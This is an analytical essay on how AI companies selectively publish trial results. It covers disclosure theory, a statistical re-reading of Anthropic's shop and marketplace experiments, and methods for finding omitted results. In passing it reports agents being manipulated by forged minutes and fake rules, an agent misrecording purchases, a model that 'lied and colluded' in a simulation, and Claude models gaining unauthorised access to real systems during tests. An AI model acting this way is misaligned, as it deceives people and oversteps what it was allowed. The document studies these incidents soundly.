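A different jury, in New Mexico, did find against Meta in September 2026, ruling that 26 of 29 public statements were wilfully deceptive (Hendrix, 2026, *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta*). A judge later imposed a $25 billion penalty (Law360, *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*). But the jury was judging what Meta had said in public about a data privacy scandal and Facebook's rules on harmful content. A penalty for false statements gives companies a reason to tell the truth, but they can also avoid it by saying less.

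### What outsiders can infer from silence

Customers could, in theory, stop a company from benefiting when it withholds results by assuming the worst about them. The economic theory of voluntary disclosure describes when this would work.

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers published in 1981, considered a seller that can stay silent but cannot lie. Suppose many companies have each tested an agent, everyone knows they have results, and those results are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If customers assume that a silent company has an average result of 50, every company with a result above 50 will publish it. The remaining companies now average 25, so those with results between 25 and 50 will publish too. That lowers the average of the rest to 12.5, and the process continues until every company with a result above 0 has a reason to publish. Customers then assume that a silent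 company has the worst possible result, and companies disclose without a law requiring it.

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 why this often fails. In his model, outsiders don't know whether a company has any evidence. A company that never ran a test can't prove that it has no result, so a company with a bad result can stay silent and look like one that never ran a test.

If 100 of 200 companies have a result and the other 100 have none, customers again start by treating silence as 50, and the 50 companies with results below 50 keep quiet. The silent group now consists of those 50 companies, which average 25, and the 100 companies without results, whose agents would have averaged 50 if tested. The whole group averages about 41.7, so companies with results between 41.7 and 50 publish. This time the average hardly moves, and it settles at 41.4, where a company at the threshold gains nothing by changing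 its decision. About 41 of the 100 companies with results stay silent permanently, even though customers reason perfectly.

More generally, if a company has evidence with probability p, the threshold t equals the average that outsiders infer from silence:

t = [(1 − p) × 50 + p × (t/100) × (t/2)] ÷ [(1 − p) + p × (t/100)]

The first term on the top line represents companies with no evidence, which average 50. The second represents companies withholding a result below t, which average t/2. The bottom line is the total share of silent companies. Solving the equation gives t = 100 × √(1 − p) ÷ (1 + √(1 − p)).

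| Probability that a company has evidence | Threshold for publishing | Average published result | Share of silent companies that are withholding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49 | 74 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 41 | 71 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 24 | 62 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 9 | 55 | 90% |
| Approaching 1 | Approaching 0 | Approaching 50 | Approaching 100% |

The true average is 50 in every row, so the third column shows how much the published results exaggerate. The exaggeration is worst when outsiders have little idea whether a test took place, which is also when they are least likely to be suspicious if a company publishes nothing. Outsiders are usually in this position with field trials of AI agents. People who don't know that a company tried its agent in a warehouse won't wonder why it hasn't published the results.

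A public record that the trial took place would change this, even if it contained no results. Suppose a company announces in March that its agent will run a warehouse until September. If it has published nothing by the following spring, outsiders can be fairly sure that it has a result and doesn't like it. For that trial, p is close to 1. It may not reach 1, because the warehouse might have closed in April, so the record should also show whether the trial finished. It should list the planned outcomes too, because customers who don't know that the company was counting damaged parcels won't notice if its report leaves them out.

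The model assumes, generously, that companies never mislead anyone about a result they publish. In practice, a company with a result of 30 might find an analysis that gives 60 instead, and a record that the trial exists wouldn't prevent that.

In the model, publishing also costs nothing. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that if publishing is costly, some companies will stay silent even when everyone knows they have evidence. If a detailed report would help rivals enough to cost a company the equivalent of 10 points, companies with results below 20 will stay silent, because a company at 20 would be worth 10 after publishing, the same as the average silent company. Some companies would therefore withhold the results of a registered trial for ordinary business reasons, but the withheld results would still be the worst ones.

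Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that outsiders draw the right conclusion from silence. The typical academic who tried to predict the nudge units' average result guessed nearly three times the true figure, despite being well placed to know that failed trials often go unpublished. If customers treat a silent company as average, the threshold stays at 50 no matter how likely the company is to have evidence. With p at 0.9, companies would then withhold half of their results instead of about a quarter. A public record is therefore of limited use unless customers, journalists or regulators check it and ask about trials with no reported results.

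### When the alarming results are the selected ones

The scale from 0 to 100 could measure how much the company wants people to believe the result instead of how well an agent performed. A company that wants stricter regulation, or wants investors to think its model is powerful, may prefer to publish frightening results. It would then withhold the trials in which nothing much happened, and its published results would exaggerate the danger for the same reason that other companies' results exaggerate success.

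David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made an accusation of this kind against Anthropic. According to eWeek, he called its behaviour a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that Anthropic was scaring people to get rules that suited it. The criticism followed repeated warnings by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could automate a large share of white-collar work. But those warnings were forecasts, and Sacks did not identify any reassuring study that Anthropic had withheld. OpenAI's critics have not identified a withheld study either, though insiders' accounts support their case. Meta's is the only case in which outsiders can point to a particular result that the company had and did not publish.

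A reader can check an alarming report in much the same way as a flattering one. If a company reports that its sales agent lied to a customer, the reader needs to know whether this happened once in twenty conversations or once in twenty thousand, and whether the team kept changing the agent's instructions until it lied. Changing the instructions like this is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but it reveals little about how often the agent would lie in an ordinary shop.

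The same company can report both alarming and reassuring results selectively. It might publish a demonstration that customers can trick AI agents into giving refunds, then report that its new safeguard stopped nearly all such attempts. It could make the problem look worse by leaving out the agents that nobody managed to trick, and make the safeguard look better by leaving out the shops where it failed. An outsider would need the full list of trials to detect either omission, and the list would be most reliable if the company added each trial before knowing the result.

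## Checking a published trial: Anthropic's shop and marketplace experiments

Outsiders rarely see a company's full list of trials, so they usually have to start with a single published report. Reading it closely can show how much that trial proves, but it won't uncover unpublished trials. The procedure below requires only the report, its footnotes and a search for other accounts of the trial.

| Step | What to find | Reason for doubt |
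|---|---|---|
| 1. Question | What the company set out to learn | The question appears only alongside its answer |
| 2. Failure | The result that would have counted as failure | Any result would have fitted the conclusion |
| 3. Runs | How many times the company ran the trial | One run, or one "typical" run out of several |
| 4. Changes | What people altered while the trial was going on | Several changes at once, with one getting the credit |
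| 5. Human help | Who approved, corrected or rescued the agent | Nobody counted the hours or the cost |
| 6. Exclusions | People, sites, days or items missing from a figure | The numbers shrink between the design and the result |
| 7. Tests | Every statistical comparison, including those in footnotes | Only significant results appear |
| 8. Headline | The sentence most people will repeat | The summary is stronger than the data |

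Anthropic's shop and marketplace make good examples because the company published so much about them, including unflattering results. Many company announcements would not give a reader any information to continue past the second step. The gaps described here are therefore not evidence that Anthropic reports its trials worse than its competitors do.

### The shop's first month

In Project Vend, Anthropic tested whether Claude could run a small shop. Anthropic wrote in its first report that an unsuccessful shop would suggest that "vibe management" would not yet follow "vibe coding", in which people give an AI loose instructions and let it write the software. The shop lost money, and Anthropic said it would not hire the model to run one. Yet in the same report, Anthropic concluded that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon".

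Those two conclusions are compatible, since a technology can be unready now and ready soon. But it is hard to think of a result that would have counted against the forecast that it will be ready soon. A profit would have supported the forecast, and Anthropic attributed the loss to faults that better tools and models could fix. The forecast may well be right, but a month of trading in one office did little to test it.

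Anthropic was candid about what went wrong. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a soft drink that costs $15 online, the model only said it would keep the request in mind. For a time, the model told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its staff discount, it said it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. These examples show what kinds of mistakes to expect from such an agent, but not how often, because Anthropic didn't say how many sales or conversations there were.

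The loss appears only as a line on a chart of the shop's net value. Lewis-Kraus reports in *What Is Claude?*, a *New Yorker* article based partly on visits to the office, that an accidental fire sale of tungsten cubes cut the shop's net worth by 17% in one day in April 2025. Because the trial covered only one shop for one month, a single joke among the customers could greatly affect the result.

The human help is harder to assess. Anthropic disclosed that Andon Labs restocked the shelves and played the wholesaler. Lewis-Kraus writes that the model's messages went to Andon's staff as a precaution, which proved necessary. Staff could therefore have stopped a foolish order that a real supplier would have accepted, and neither Anthropic nor Lewis-Kraus reports how often they did.

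### Phase two, when everything changed together

By December 2025 the shop was doing much better. Anthropic reported that weeks with a negative profit margin had been "largely eliminated", but it had changed a great deal in the meantime:

- It replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and rewrote the instructions.
- It added a customer database, a web browser, reminders, a display of what each item had cost, and a way to collect payment before ordering.
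- It gave the shopkeeper two AI colleagues, a chief executive called Seymour Cash and a maker of branded clothing called Clothius.
- It opened a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London.

Any of these could have caused the improvement. Anthropic thought one of the most useful changes was making the shopkeeper check prices and delivery times before quoting them. That is plausible, but the report doesn't compare shops with and without this rule. Once there were shops in three cities, Anthropic could have introduced a change in one and not the others.

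A partial report on the AI chief executive could easily have misled readers. After it took over, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. A company could have published only those two accurate figures as proof that AI agents need an AI boss. Anthropic also reported that refunds had tripled, store credits had doubled, and the chief executive had approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it had refused them. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money in spite of the new boss, and noted that the staff had grown tired of haggling, which would have reduced discounts whoever was in charge.

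The profit claim also needs checking, because it depends on which costs are counted. The second report charts profit for all locations combined, but the text gives no totals for revenue, costs or profit. Andon Labs bought a laser-etching machine that made it much easier to profit from tungsten cubes, and the result depends on whether the shop paid for it. Anthropic also says the agents needed "a great deal of human support", some of it to get them out of awkward situations with customers. If a hypothetical shop made $300 a week after paying for its stock, and staff spent ten hours a week fixing its mistakes at $30 an hour, counting their wages would reduce its profit to zero.

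The numerical goals quoted in the report, such as selling 100 items in a week, were targets that the AI chief executive was to set for the shopkeeper, not primary outcomes for the trial. One of the chief executive's messages gave a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter, when sales stood at $2,649.20. The report does not state whether the shop reached this target.

Anthropic fairly called the project a "free-form experiment", which signals that its findings are exploratory. It also admitted that the business had expanded before it could reliably profit from even its most popular items. The Decoder, a technology news site, was less careful and reported that the shop "is now profitable".

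### The newsroom test and later accounts

The best outside evidence comes from journalists at the *Wall Street Journal*, whom Anthropic invited to try the shopkeeper in their newsroom. Joanna Stern's account, republished by To Vima, covers three weeks from mid-November 2025. The newsroom first received the phase-one setup with Sonnet 3.7. Nearly 70 journalists tried to manipulate it, and one persuaded it to stop charging by citing an invented company rule. The shopkeeper gave away a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, and was soon more than $1,000 in the red.

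After a week, Anthropic switched to the phase-two setup, with Sonnet 4.5 and the AI chief executive. The new version held firm for a while. Then a reporter produced forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended the chief executive's authority and all profit-making. Both agents accepted the minutes as real, and everything was free again.

The *Journal* newsroom test was Project Vend's closest thing to a side-by-side comparison, because both versions served the same customers in the same place. The improvement looks much smaller there than on Anthropic's profit chart. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the newer version, since the journalists had already had a week's practice. They were also trying to break it, which most shop customers wouldn't do. Still, the newsroom result should be reported alongside the office one. Anthropic's report mentioned the test and directed readers to the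 *Journal*'s story, but its text left out the loss, and it isn't clear whether the profit chart includes the newsroom.

Stern considered the trial a complete disaster. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous behaviour, told her it was enormous progress because earlier models would have done far worse. He could be right, but nobody had written down beforehand how poor a result would count as a disappointment.

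People watching a trial can help an agent fail as well as succeed, and human decisions also affected the losses here. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, the agent could spend no more than $80 on a purchase by itself, so a person presumably approved the PlayStation, perhaps because buying it made the experiment more interesting.

Anthropic does not appear to have published a report on a third phase. At a conference in June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson said that six months after the shop opened, it was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring", and he doubted that humans could do much better (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). He gave no figures. Roughly six months after the opening, Anthropic was reporting that the agents still needed a great deal of support.

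Andon Labs has since moved to larger businesses, and much of the public evidence about them consists of stories. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the company's account of an agent that ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. Lichtenberg describes an Andon agent that bought conference supplies for about 25 *Fortune* journalists. It lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered everything the night before, and the goods arrived just in time. A report that measured only whether the supplies arrived would have counted this as a success.

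As an outcome measure, profit has the same weakness. In July 2026 Andon Labs published new results from its simulated vending business. *AI Got Downright Ruthless When Told to Run a Vending Machine* (LampLighter, 2026) quotes TechCrunch's summary that Claude Opus 5 had "lied and colluded" its way to the top. A shop trial therefore needs at least one measure of how the agent treats people, or a dishonest agent could easily pass it.

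### How the marketplace worked

Project Deal was a more rigorous study. In December 2025 Anthropic recruited 69 employees, gave each a $100 budget, and had Claude interview them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. An agent then traded for each person in the company's chat system and could not consult them. Anthropic wanted to know whether agents could make deals that people would be happy with, and whether stronger models would have an advantage.

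Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once, with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and participants exchanged the goods in its 186 deals, worth just over $4,000. They learned which market was real only after filling in a survey about all four.

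These were good choices. Random assignment means that Opus users were not, on average, keener traders with better things to sell. Not telling people which market was real gave them a reason to take all four seriously. Running each type of market twice showed how much the number of deals could vary between runs, so that a single run could have given Anthropic a quite different number to report. The blogger dgallitelli, using the study's 11-page appendix, gives figures that add up to 364 deals in the two mixed markets, out of 782 in all. By subtraction, the second all-Opus market must have produced about 232 deals, a quarter more than the real one, with the same model, people and goods.

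The comparison between the models comes entirely from the mixed markets, where nothing changed hands, so nobody lost money when Haiku bargained badly for them. Project Deal was therefore a field trial of whether agents can trade for people, with an added realistic simulation to test whether stronger models do better.

Anthropic's article does not mention a plan made beforehand, and dgallitelli says the company neither preregistered the study nor released its data. Still, Anthropic must have decided to compare Opus with Haiku before the markets opened, because it had to assign the models. No similar evidence shows when it decided which prices to compare or chose to sort people by how aggressively they had told their agents to bargain.

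### What the stronger model gained

Opus users completed about two more deals on average than Haiku users. Anthropic estimated this with a regression, a statistical model that here compared each person's results across the two mixed markets. The appendix figures quoted by dgallitelli allow a rough check. If each deal is counted once for the buyer and once for the seller, Opus agents took part 427 times and Haiku agents 301 times. Assuming half the agents ran on each model, that is about 6.2 deals per Opus agent and 4.4 per Haiku agent. The difference of 1.8 is close to Anthropic's estimate.

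The evidence on prices is weaker. The most direct comparison covers items that sold in both mixed markets, once through an Opus agent and once through a Haiku agent. Opus sold them for $3.64 more on average, but only 44 of about 575 listed items qualified, and these weren't randomly selected, even though the models were randomly assigned. Anthropic acknowledges a related problem in a footnote to its larger price analysis of all 782 deals. If Opus was better at finding good opportunities, the estimates might overstate its bargaining skill.

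Anthropic illustrated the price gap with a broken folding bike, which Opus sold for $65 and Haiku for $38, and a lab-grown ruby, which they sold for $65 and $35 respectively. These gaps of $27 and $30 are seven or eight times the average gap of $3.64. Anthropic gave the bike its own graphic, which The Decoder reproduced, so many readers will remember that example rather than the average.

Another comparison in the article has a similar problem, because buyers represented by Haiku, the weaker model, didn't buy the same goods as those represented by Opus. Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a difference of $5.55. When Anthropic adjusted for the item, it estimated that an Opus buyer saved $2.45, less than half the raw difference.

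The summary also says participants "even stated a willingness to pay" for a similar service. The article gives the figure, 46%, further down. The participants worked for the company that made the agents, and each had just received $100 to spend through them.

Some of the most useful results were nulls, meaning tests that found no statistically significant difference. About 41% of participants had told their agents to bargain aggressively, according to dgallitelli. Their goods sold for roughly $6 more, but they had also asked for about $26 more. After Anthropic adjusted for the asking price, the advantage shrank to about $1 and was not significant. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less either. Anthropic could have reported only the $6 difference, which would have suggested that aggressive bargaining helps sellers.

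### Ten tests and one correction

Anthropic's footnotes give p-values for ten main comparisons, and four are below 0.05. Even if the choice of model and the bargaining instructions had made no difference, ten independent tests would have had a 40% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05.

Holm's correction keeps the chance of even one false positive in the whole set at 5% or less. The reader orders the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 divided by ten, the second with 0.05 divided by nine, and so on. The first result with a p-value above its threshold, and all those after it, count as not significant.

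| Comparison | Estimate | P-value | Holm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals completed, Opus v Haiku | +2.07 | 0.001 | 0.0050 |
| Price of the same item, sold by Opus v Haiku | +$3.64 | 0.011 | 0.0056 |
| Price paid by Opus buyers | −$2.45 | 0.015 | 0.0063 |
| Price received by Opus sellers, all deals | +$2.68 | 0.030 | 0.0071 |
| Chance that an item sells, Opus v Haiku | +6.63 points | 0.057 | 0.0083 |
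| Aggressive sellers' gain, given their asking price | +$0.95 | 0.275 | 0.0100 |
| People ranking their Opus market above their Haiku one | 17 v 11 | 0.345 | 0.0125 |
| Satisfaction with deals on a 1–7 scale, Opus v Haiku | +0.217 | 0.378 | 0.0167 |
| Chance that an aggressive seller's item sells | +5.2 points | 0.43 | 0.0250 |
| Price paid by aggressive buyers | +$0.56 | 0.778 | 0.0500 |

Only the result for the number of deals remains significant after correcting for multiple tests. The next p-value, 0.011, is about twice its threshold, so all three price results fail. The deals result, with a p-value of 0.001, would pass even in a set of 50 tests, which is reassuring because Anthropic ran more than ten. The appendix also has a p-value of 0.052 for the aggressive sellers' original $6 result, and more than one version of the fairness test, according to dgallitelli.

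This is a strict reading of the evidence. Holm's method is valid however the tests are related, but it can be too strict when they overlap. These tests overlap a lot. For example, the two estimates of what Opus sellers gained use many of the same sales. Chance alone is also unlikely to produce so many low p-values. With ten independent tests and no real effects, four or more would fall below 0.05 only about once in a thousand sets. That figure is too low here because related tests tend to produce false positives together, but the price results all point the same way and fit earlier research on negotiation between AI models, which Anthropic cites.

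The correction also puts companies that report all their tests at a disadvantage. Suppose Anthropic had published only its four significant results and left out the other six. A reader applying Holm's correction to those four would start with a threshold of 0.0125, and all four would pass. Anthropic's price findings fail because it also reported its null results. Anyone using the correction to compare two companies' reports should first check whether both have published all their tests.

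Even when every test is visible, someone has to decide which ones to group together when correcting for multiple comparisons. If a reader groups only the five comparisons of how well Opus and Haiku traded, three remain significant: the number of deals, the price of the same item, and the price paid by buyers. There are arguments for a set of five and for a set of ten, but nobody can choose between them impartially after seeing the p-values. An analysis plan would have settled the choice in advance. Without one, it is reasonable to accept that Opus made more deals and to treat its price advantage as likely but uncertain in size.

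### Did people fail to notice?

Most attention went to the finding that people with the weaker model didn't know they were worse off. Anthropic wrote in its summary that they "didn't notice their disadvantage", and The Decoder used blunter wording in its headline, "the losers don't even notice".

Much of the evidence comes from a survey question that asked people to rank their results in the four markets from best to worst. Of the 28 people who had used Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time, so the difference was not statistically significant.

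The lack of a significant result doesn't show that people had no preference. Seventeen out of 28 is 61%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 40% to 80%. The data are consistent with the model making no difference to people's rankings, but also with a large majority preferring what Opus got them. The result would have been significant only if at least 20 of the 28 had preferred their Opus results. Even if 70% of all users had that preference, a sample this small would fail to reach significance nearly half the time.

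People's rankings of the markets also don't show whether they noticed that one model was better. Someone might see that Haiku got a poor price for their bike and still rank that market first because they got a lamp they loved there. Another person might prefer the Opus results without suspecting that a better model was responsible.

The ratings of individual deals give Anthropic's claim more support. On a seven-point scale, average fairness was 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku, although dgallitelli gives slightly different decimals from the appendix. The scale ran from unfair to one party to unfair to the other, and the article doesn't specify which party was at which end. If the parties were the buyer and the seller, an Opus user's advantage when buying would have cancelled out their advantage when selling, so the averages would have matched even if people had noticed both.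 Satisfaction was slightly higher with Opus, but not significantly.

A direct test would tell people that one of two markets had given them a weaker agent and ask them to guess which. With 28 people, the margin of error on the share who guessed correctly would be about 19 percentage points. Reducing it to five points would take about 400 people. Anthropic had 69 volunteers, and 52 of them finished the survey. Later in the article, Anthropic says more cautiously that people "didn't seem to notice", and adds that it hadn't designed the experiment to look deeply into the question. The headlines might have been more cautious if the summary had used that wording.

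## Finding omitted results in documents and later disclosures

To find what a company left out of its report, an outsider has to compare the report with other sources. For a trial of an AI agent, these are usually announcements, system cards, partners' statements and court papers. It makes sense to start with the sources that are cheapest to check. The costs in this table are rough guesses for a single product.

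| Method | Cost | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| List what the company announced and check what appeared | An afternoon | An announced trial with no published result | Trials the company never announced |
| Compare successive system cards | A day or two | A test that disappeared or changed | Why it disappeared |
| Compare the company's account with those of partners, customers and outside evaluators | Days or weeks | Results the company omitted or played down | Anything the others didn't see or can't discuss |
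| Use staff testimony and court records | Months or years | A particular withheld result | How typical that result is |
| Ask for the denominator and check the answer | An email to ask, and inside access to check | How many trials there were | Trials nobody recorded |

### Announcements and system cards

Companies announce trials freely because a new trial has no bad results yet. An outsider can use press releases, partners' posts and conference talks to list each trial's site, start date and promised measures, then look for matching results a year later. For Project Vend, this check would show that the London shop has no separate published profit figure, perhaps only because one combined chart was easier to read than three.

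System cards are easy to compare because many developers publish one with each major model. An outsider can mark each test as kept, changed, dropped or new from one card to the next. A dropped test deserves the most attention if the previous model did badly on it. Developers also drop tests for the good reason that every new model gets nearly full marks on them.

Keyword searches are unreliable for finding omitted results because developers label the same information differently. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined the documents for five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It found 947 different section names, and usage information alone appeared under 97 labels. An outsider therefore has to read the whole card before recording a test as dropped.

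A test can also keep its name while its conditions change. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's report on its o3 model. The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well a model solves problems in laboratory work. OpenAI used a version with one correct choice per question, on which o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models on the harder version it recommends, in which the model must pick every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. These scores showed a clear improvement in a potentially dangerous skill, where OpenAI's had suggested none. But SecureBio published its recommended method after OpenAI's report, so the difference isn't evidence that OpenAI was hiding anything.

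Some documents change after publication. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the Claude Mythos Preview model on 7 April. Three days later, it clarified that its red-teaming had covered one key component of a monitoring system and not the full system. Anthropic recorded the correction in a changelog at the front, where it is easy to find. When a company doesn't keep a changelog, an outsider can look for old copies in the Internet Archive. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) used copies from up to a year earlier when they examined the public documents of nine AI providers.

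Their survey also found that seven of the nine providers published numerical safety results, but none published enough for an outsider to confirm that customers were using the version the company had tested. A provider can change a model's instructions or safety filters without renaming the model, so even a complete and accurate system card may describe a version that is no longer in use.

### Partners, evaluators, staff and courts

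Someone else who saw the trial may have reported what the company left out, as the *Wall Street Journal* did when it reported that the shop in its newsroom had lost money. Outside researchers can sometimes find more than the company disclosed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, researchers said in September 2026 that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten undisclosed sites.

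Even for benchmarks, a second party rarely reports the same result. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered more than 100,000 results for *Evaluation Cards*, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Different test settings could explain many of these disagreements, since 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. A disagreement is a good reason to ask both parties how they ran the test, but it isn't proof that either was dishonest.

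Contracts can make second accounts even rarer. Six of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's survey had terms of service that restricted benchmarking or banned competitive uses in ways that might discourage outside testing. A partner that wants more work from the company also has a reason to soften its account.

An evaluator with its own access is more useful. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published their assessment of Anthropic's models, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, together with an internal review and an independent one by METR, so readers could compare all three. In August 2026, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gave an outside account of a hacking incident that OpenAI had disclosed five weeks earlier.

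Staff testimony and court records take longer to appear, and outsiders have little control over when they do. In Meta's case, court papers identified a specific withheld study, but insiders' accounts of OpenAI did not identify one. Even vague testimony can point outsiders to records that are easier to search. If a former employee mentions trials in hospitals, for instance, the hospitals' announcements may show which ones took part.

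The most direct method is to ask the company how many field trials of the agent it started last year, how many finished, and how many it has published. Many companies won't answer. The 2025 AI Agent Index gave developers four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% had responded by publication, and four of the 30 had made substantive comments. An answer may also be wrong, as Chan's team found when it asked researchers about unreported outcomes.

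Checking the answer requires access to the company's records. Anthropic removed some text from the public version of an April 2026 risk report, but said it would show that text to technical staff and some outside reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that by October the company had given METR's researchers employee-level access to internal systems for safety reviews. An evaluator with that much access could count the trials itself, if its agreement covered them and let it publish the number.

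### Innocent and suspicious gaps

When a company discloses that it left out a result and explains why, readers can more easily judge whether it would also have left out a flattering one. Willison's blog quotes an example from the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests, which placed the model in extreme situations, because the model's responses had often identified them as tests. A model may behave better than usual when it detects a test, so the missing scores could well have been flattering. Anthropic had more to gain by publishing them without a warning than by withholding them.

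In an invented case, a company reports in three successive system cards that 2%, 3% and then 5% of customers complained about its support agent. The fourth card still gives the agent's speed but omits complaints without explanation. This is suspicious both because the complaint rate had been rising and because the company kept the more flattering measure. There could still be an innocent explanation. For example, the client that collected the complaints may have ended its contract. The outsider should ask whether the company still has the figure and when it decided to leave it out. A decision made before the results came in would be much less worrying than one made afterwards.

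Reed and colleagues used a sensible rule for details that developers said they had left out for security reasons. They treated such a detail as reported if a third party had vouched for it.

### Surveys of what developers leave out

In the AI Agent Index, 25 of 30 agents had no published internal safety results, and 23 had no information on third-party testing. Only four of the 13 agents with the most autonomy had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that public information was missing for 198 of 1,350 entries across all topics. Since 135 of those gaps were among the 240 safety entries, information was missing for 56% of safety entries and about 6% of the rest. Poor documentation in general can't explain this difference. Leon Staufer, who led the project, called it "a weaker form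 of safety washing".

Staufer and colleagues searched public information and did no testing of their own, so their survey can't establish whether the developers of 25 agents suppressed results. Some may never have tested their agents. Others may have relied on tests of the underlying model, which were not counted in the index, or shown results privately to business customers. The researchers also found published security incidents or concerns for only five agents, which could mean that problems were rare or that few developers had looked for them.

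A survey of tests that definitely took place avoids part of this uncertainty. Reed and colleagues checked three model reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The reports, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were among the most detailed of the time. The tests were benchmarks, but a reader of a field trial would want many of the same details.

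Of the 23 criteria the team considered, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one report, and seven were met by none. For instance, no report included a sample question from its tests, full details of how testers had tried to get the model's best performance, or a specific result that would have disproved its conclusions. Coverage also varied within a single report. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and eight of 22 for another. Google met no more than five of 19 for any test.

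Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed's team added experts' scores from other publications, the model was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test. Readers of the original report would have learned that the model had improved, but not that it was performing about as well as experts or better. The team could fill the gap in Google's report without the company's help, but could not do the same for Anthropic's private set of 33 questions on biological weapons, because outsiders had no sample question to show what the set tested.

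Leaving out one stage of testing can mislead even more. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that companies should test a model both before and after adding safeguards. The first test estimates what someone could do with the model after getting past the safeguards, and the second shows how well the safeguards work in the product.

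Suppose two agents each complete two of 100 attempted frauds with their safeguards on. Without safeguards, the first agent completes 60 and the second still completes two. A company that published only the results with safeguards would make the agents look equally safe, although the first would be far more dangerous if an attacker got around its safeguards. The second agent may just be bad at fraud, and its results don't show that its safeguards work. If the company published only the results from tests without safeguards, the first agent would look dangerous even in a product whose safeguards stop nearly every attempt.

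When Bowen's team reviewed company practice in early 2025, OpenAI had published results for o1 both with safeguards and with few refusals. Google had published only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5, and Anthropic only results with few refusals for Claude 3 and 3.5. Meta summed up its weapons tests of Llama 3.1 in one sentence, without specifying which version it had tested. Those models are now old, but a reader can still ask which version was tested when a company makes a new safety claim.

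Surveys have also found that developers disclose little about what happens after a model's release. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores major developers on what they disclose about their models, and its 2025 edition identified this as one of the weakest areas, according to Abraham and Bucknall. Their own 2026 scorecard, which covers only changes after release, gave the nine providers an average of 44% of the available points. Meta got 22%, OpenAI about 62%, and Cohere about 63%. One person scored the providers and a co-author then audited the evidence, so small differences between companies don't mean much.

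### Results the company didn't know it had

All these methods depend on someone at the company knowing the result. In 2026 Anthropic found serious incidents in its own records that it had missed for months.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | The earliest of four incidents takes place |
| April | The earliest of the other three takes place |
| 18 July | A Claude model sends a false tip to a Philadelphia police website |
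| 21 July | OpenAI discloses a break-in by its own models |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic searches its records and finds three incidents |
| 27 July | It notifies its testing partner and contacts the affected organisations |
| 30 July | It publishes the three incidents |
| August | It finds the January incident |
| 9 September | It publishes the January incident and the results of a much larger search |
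| 7 October | It tells the Philadelphia police about the tip |
| 9 October | It publishes a report on less serious cases |

OpenAI's disclosure prompted the first search. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six runs, across three incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests that Anthropic had intended as simulations. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach before publishing had not noticed anything.

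The internal search had missed some transcripts (records of the runs), including that of the January incident. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for an outside investigation by METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts from its red team, other tests, training environments, subagents (agents that work for other agents) and other sources. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

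This result is reassuring but less conclusive than its size suggests. The search found all four known incidents, but a search that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic described the records as coming from testing, training and similar work, so the search can't establish how often such incidents happen when customers use Claude.

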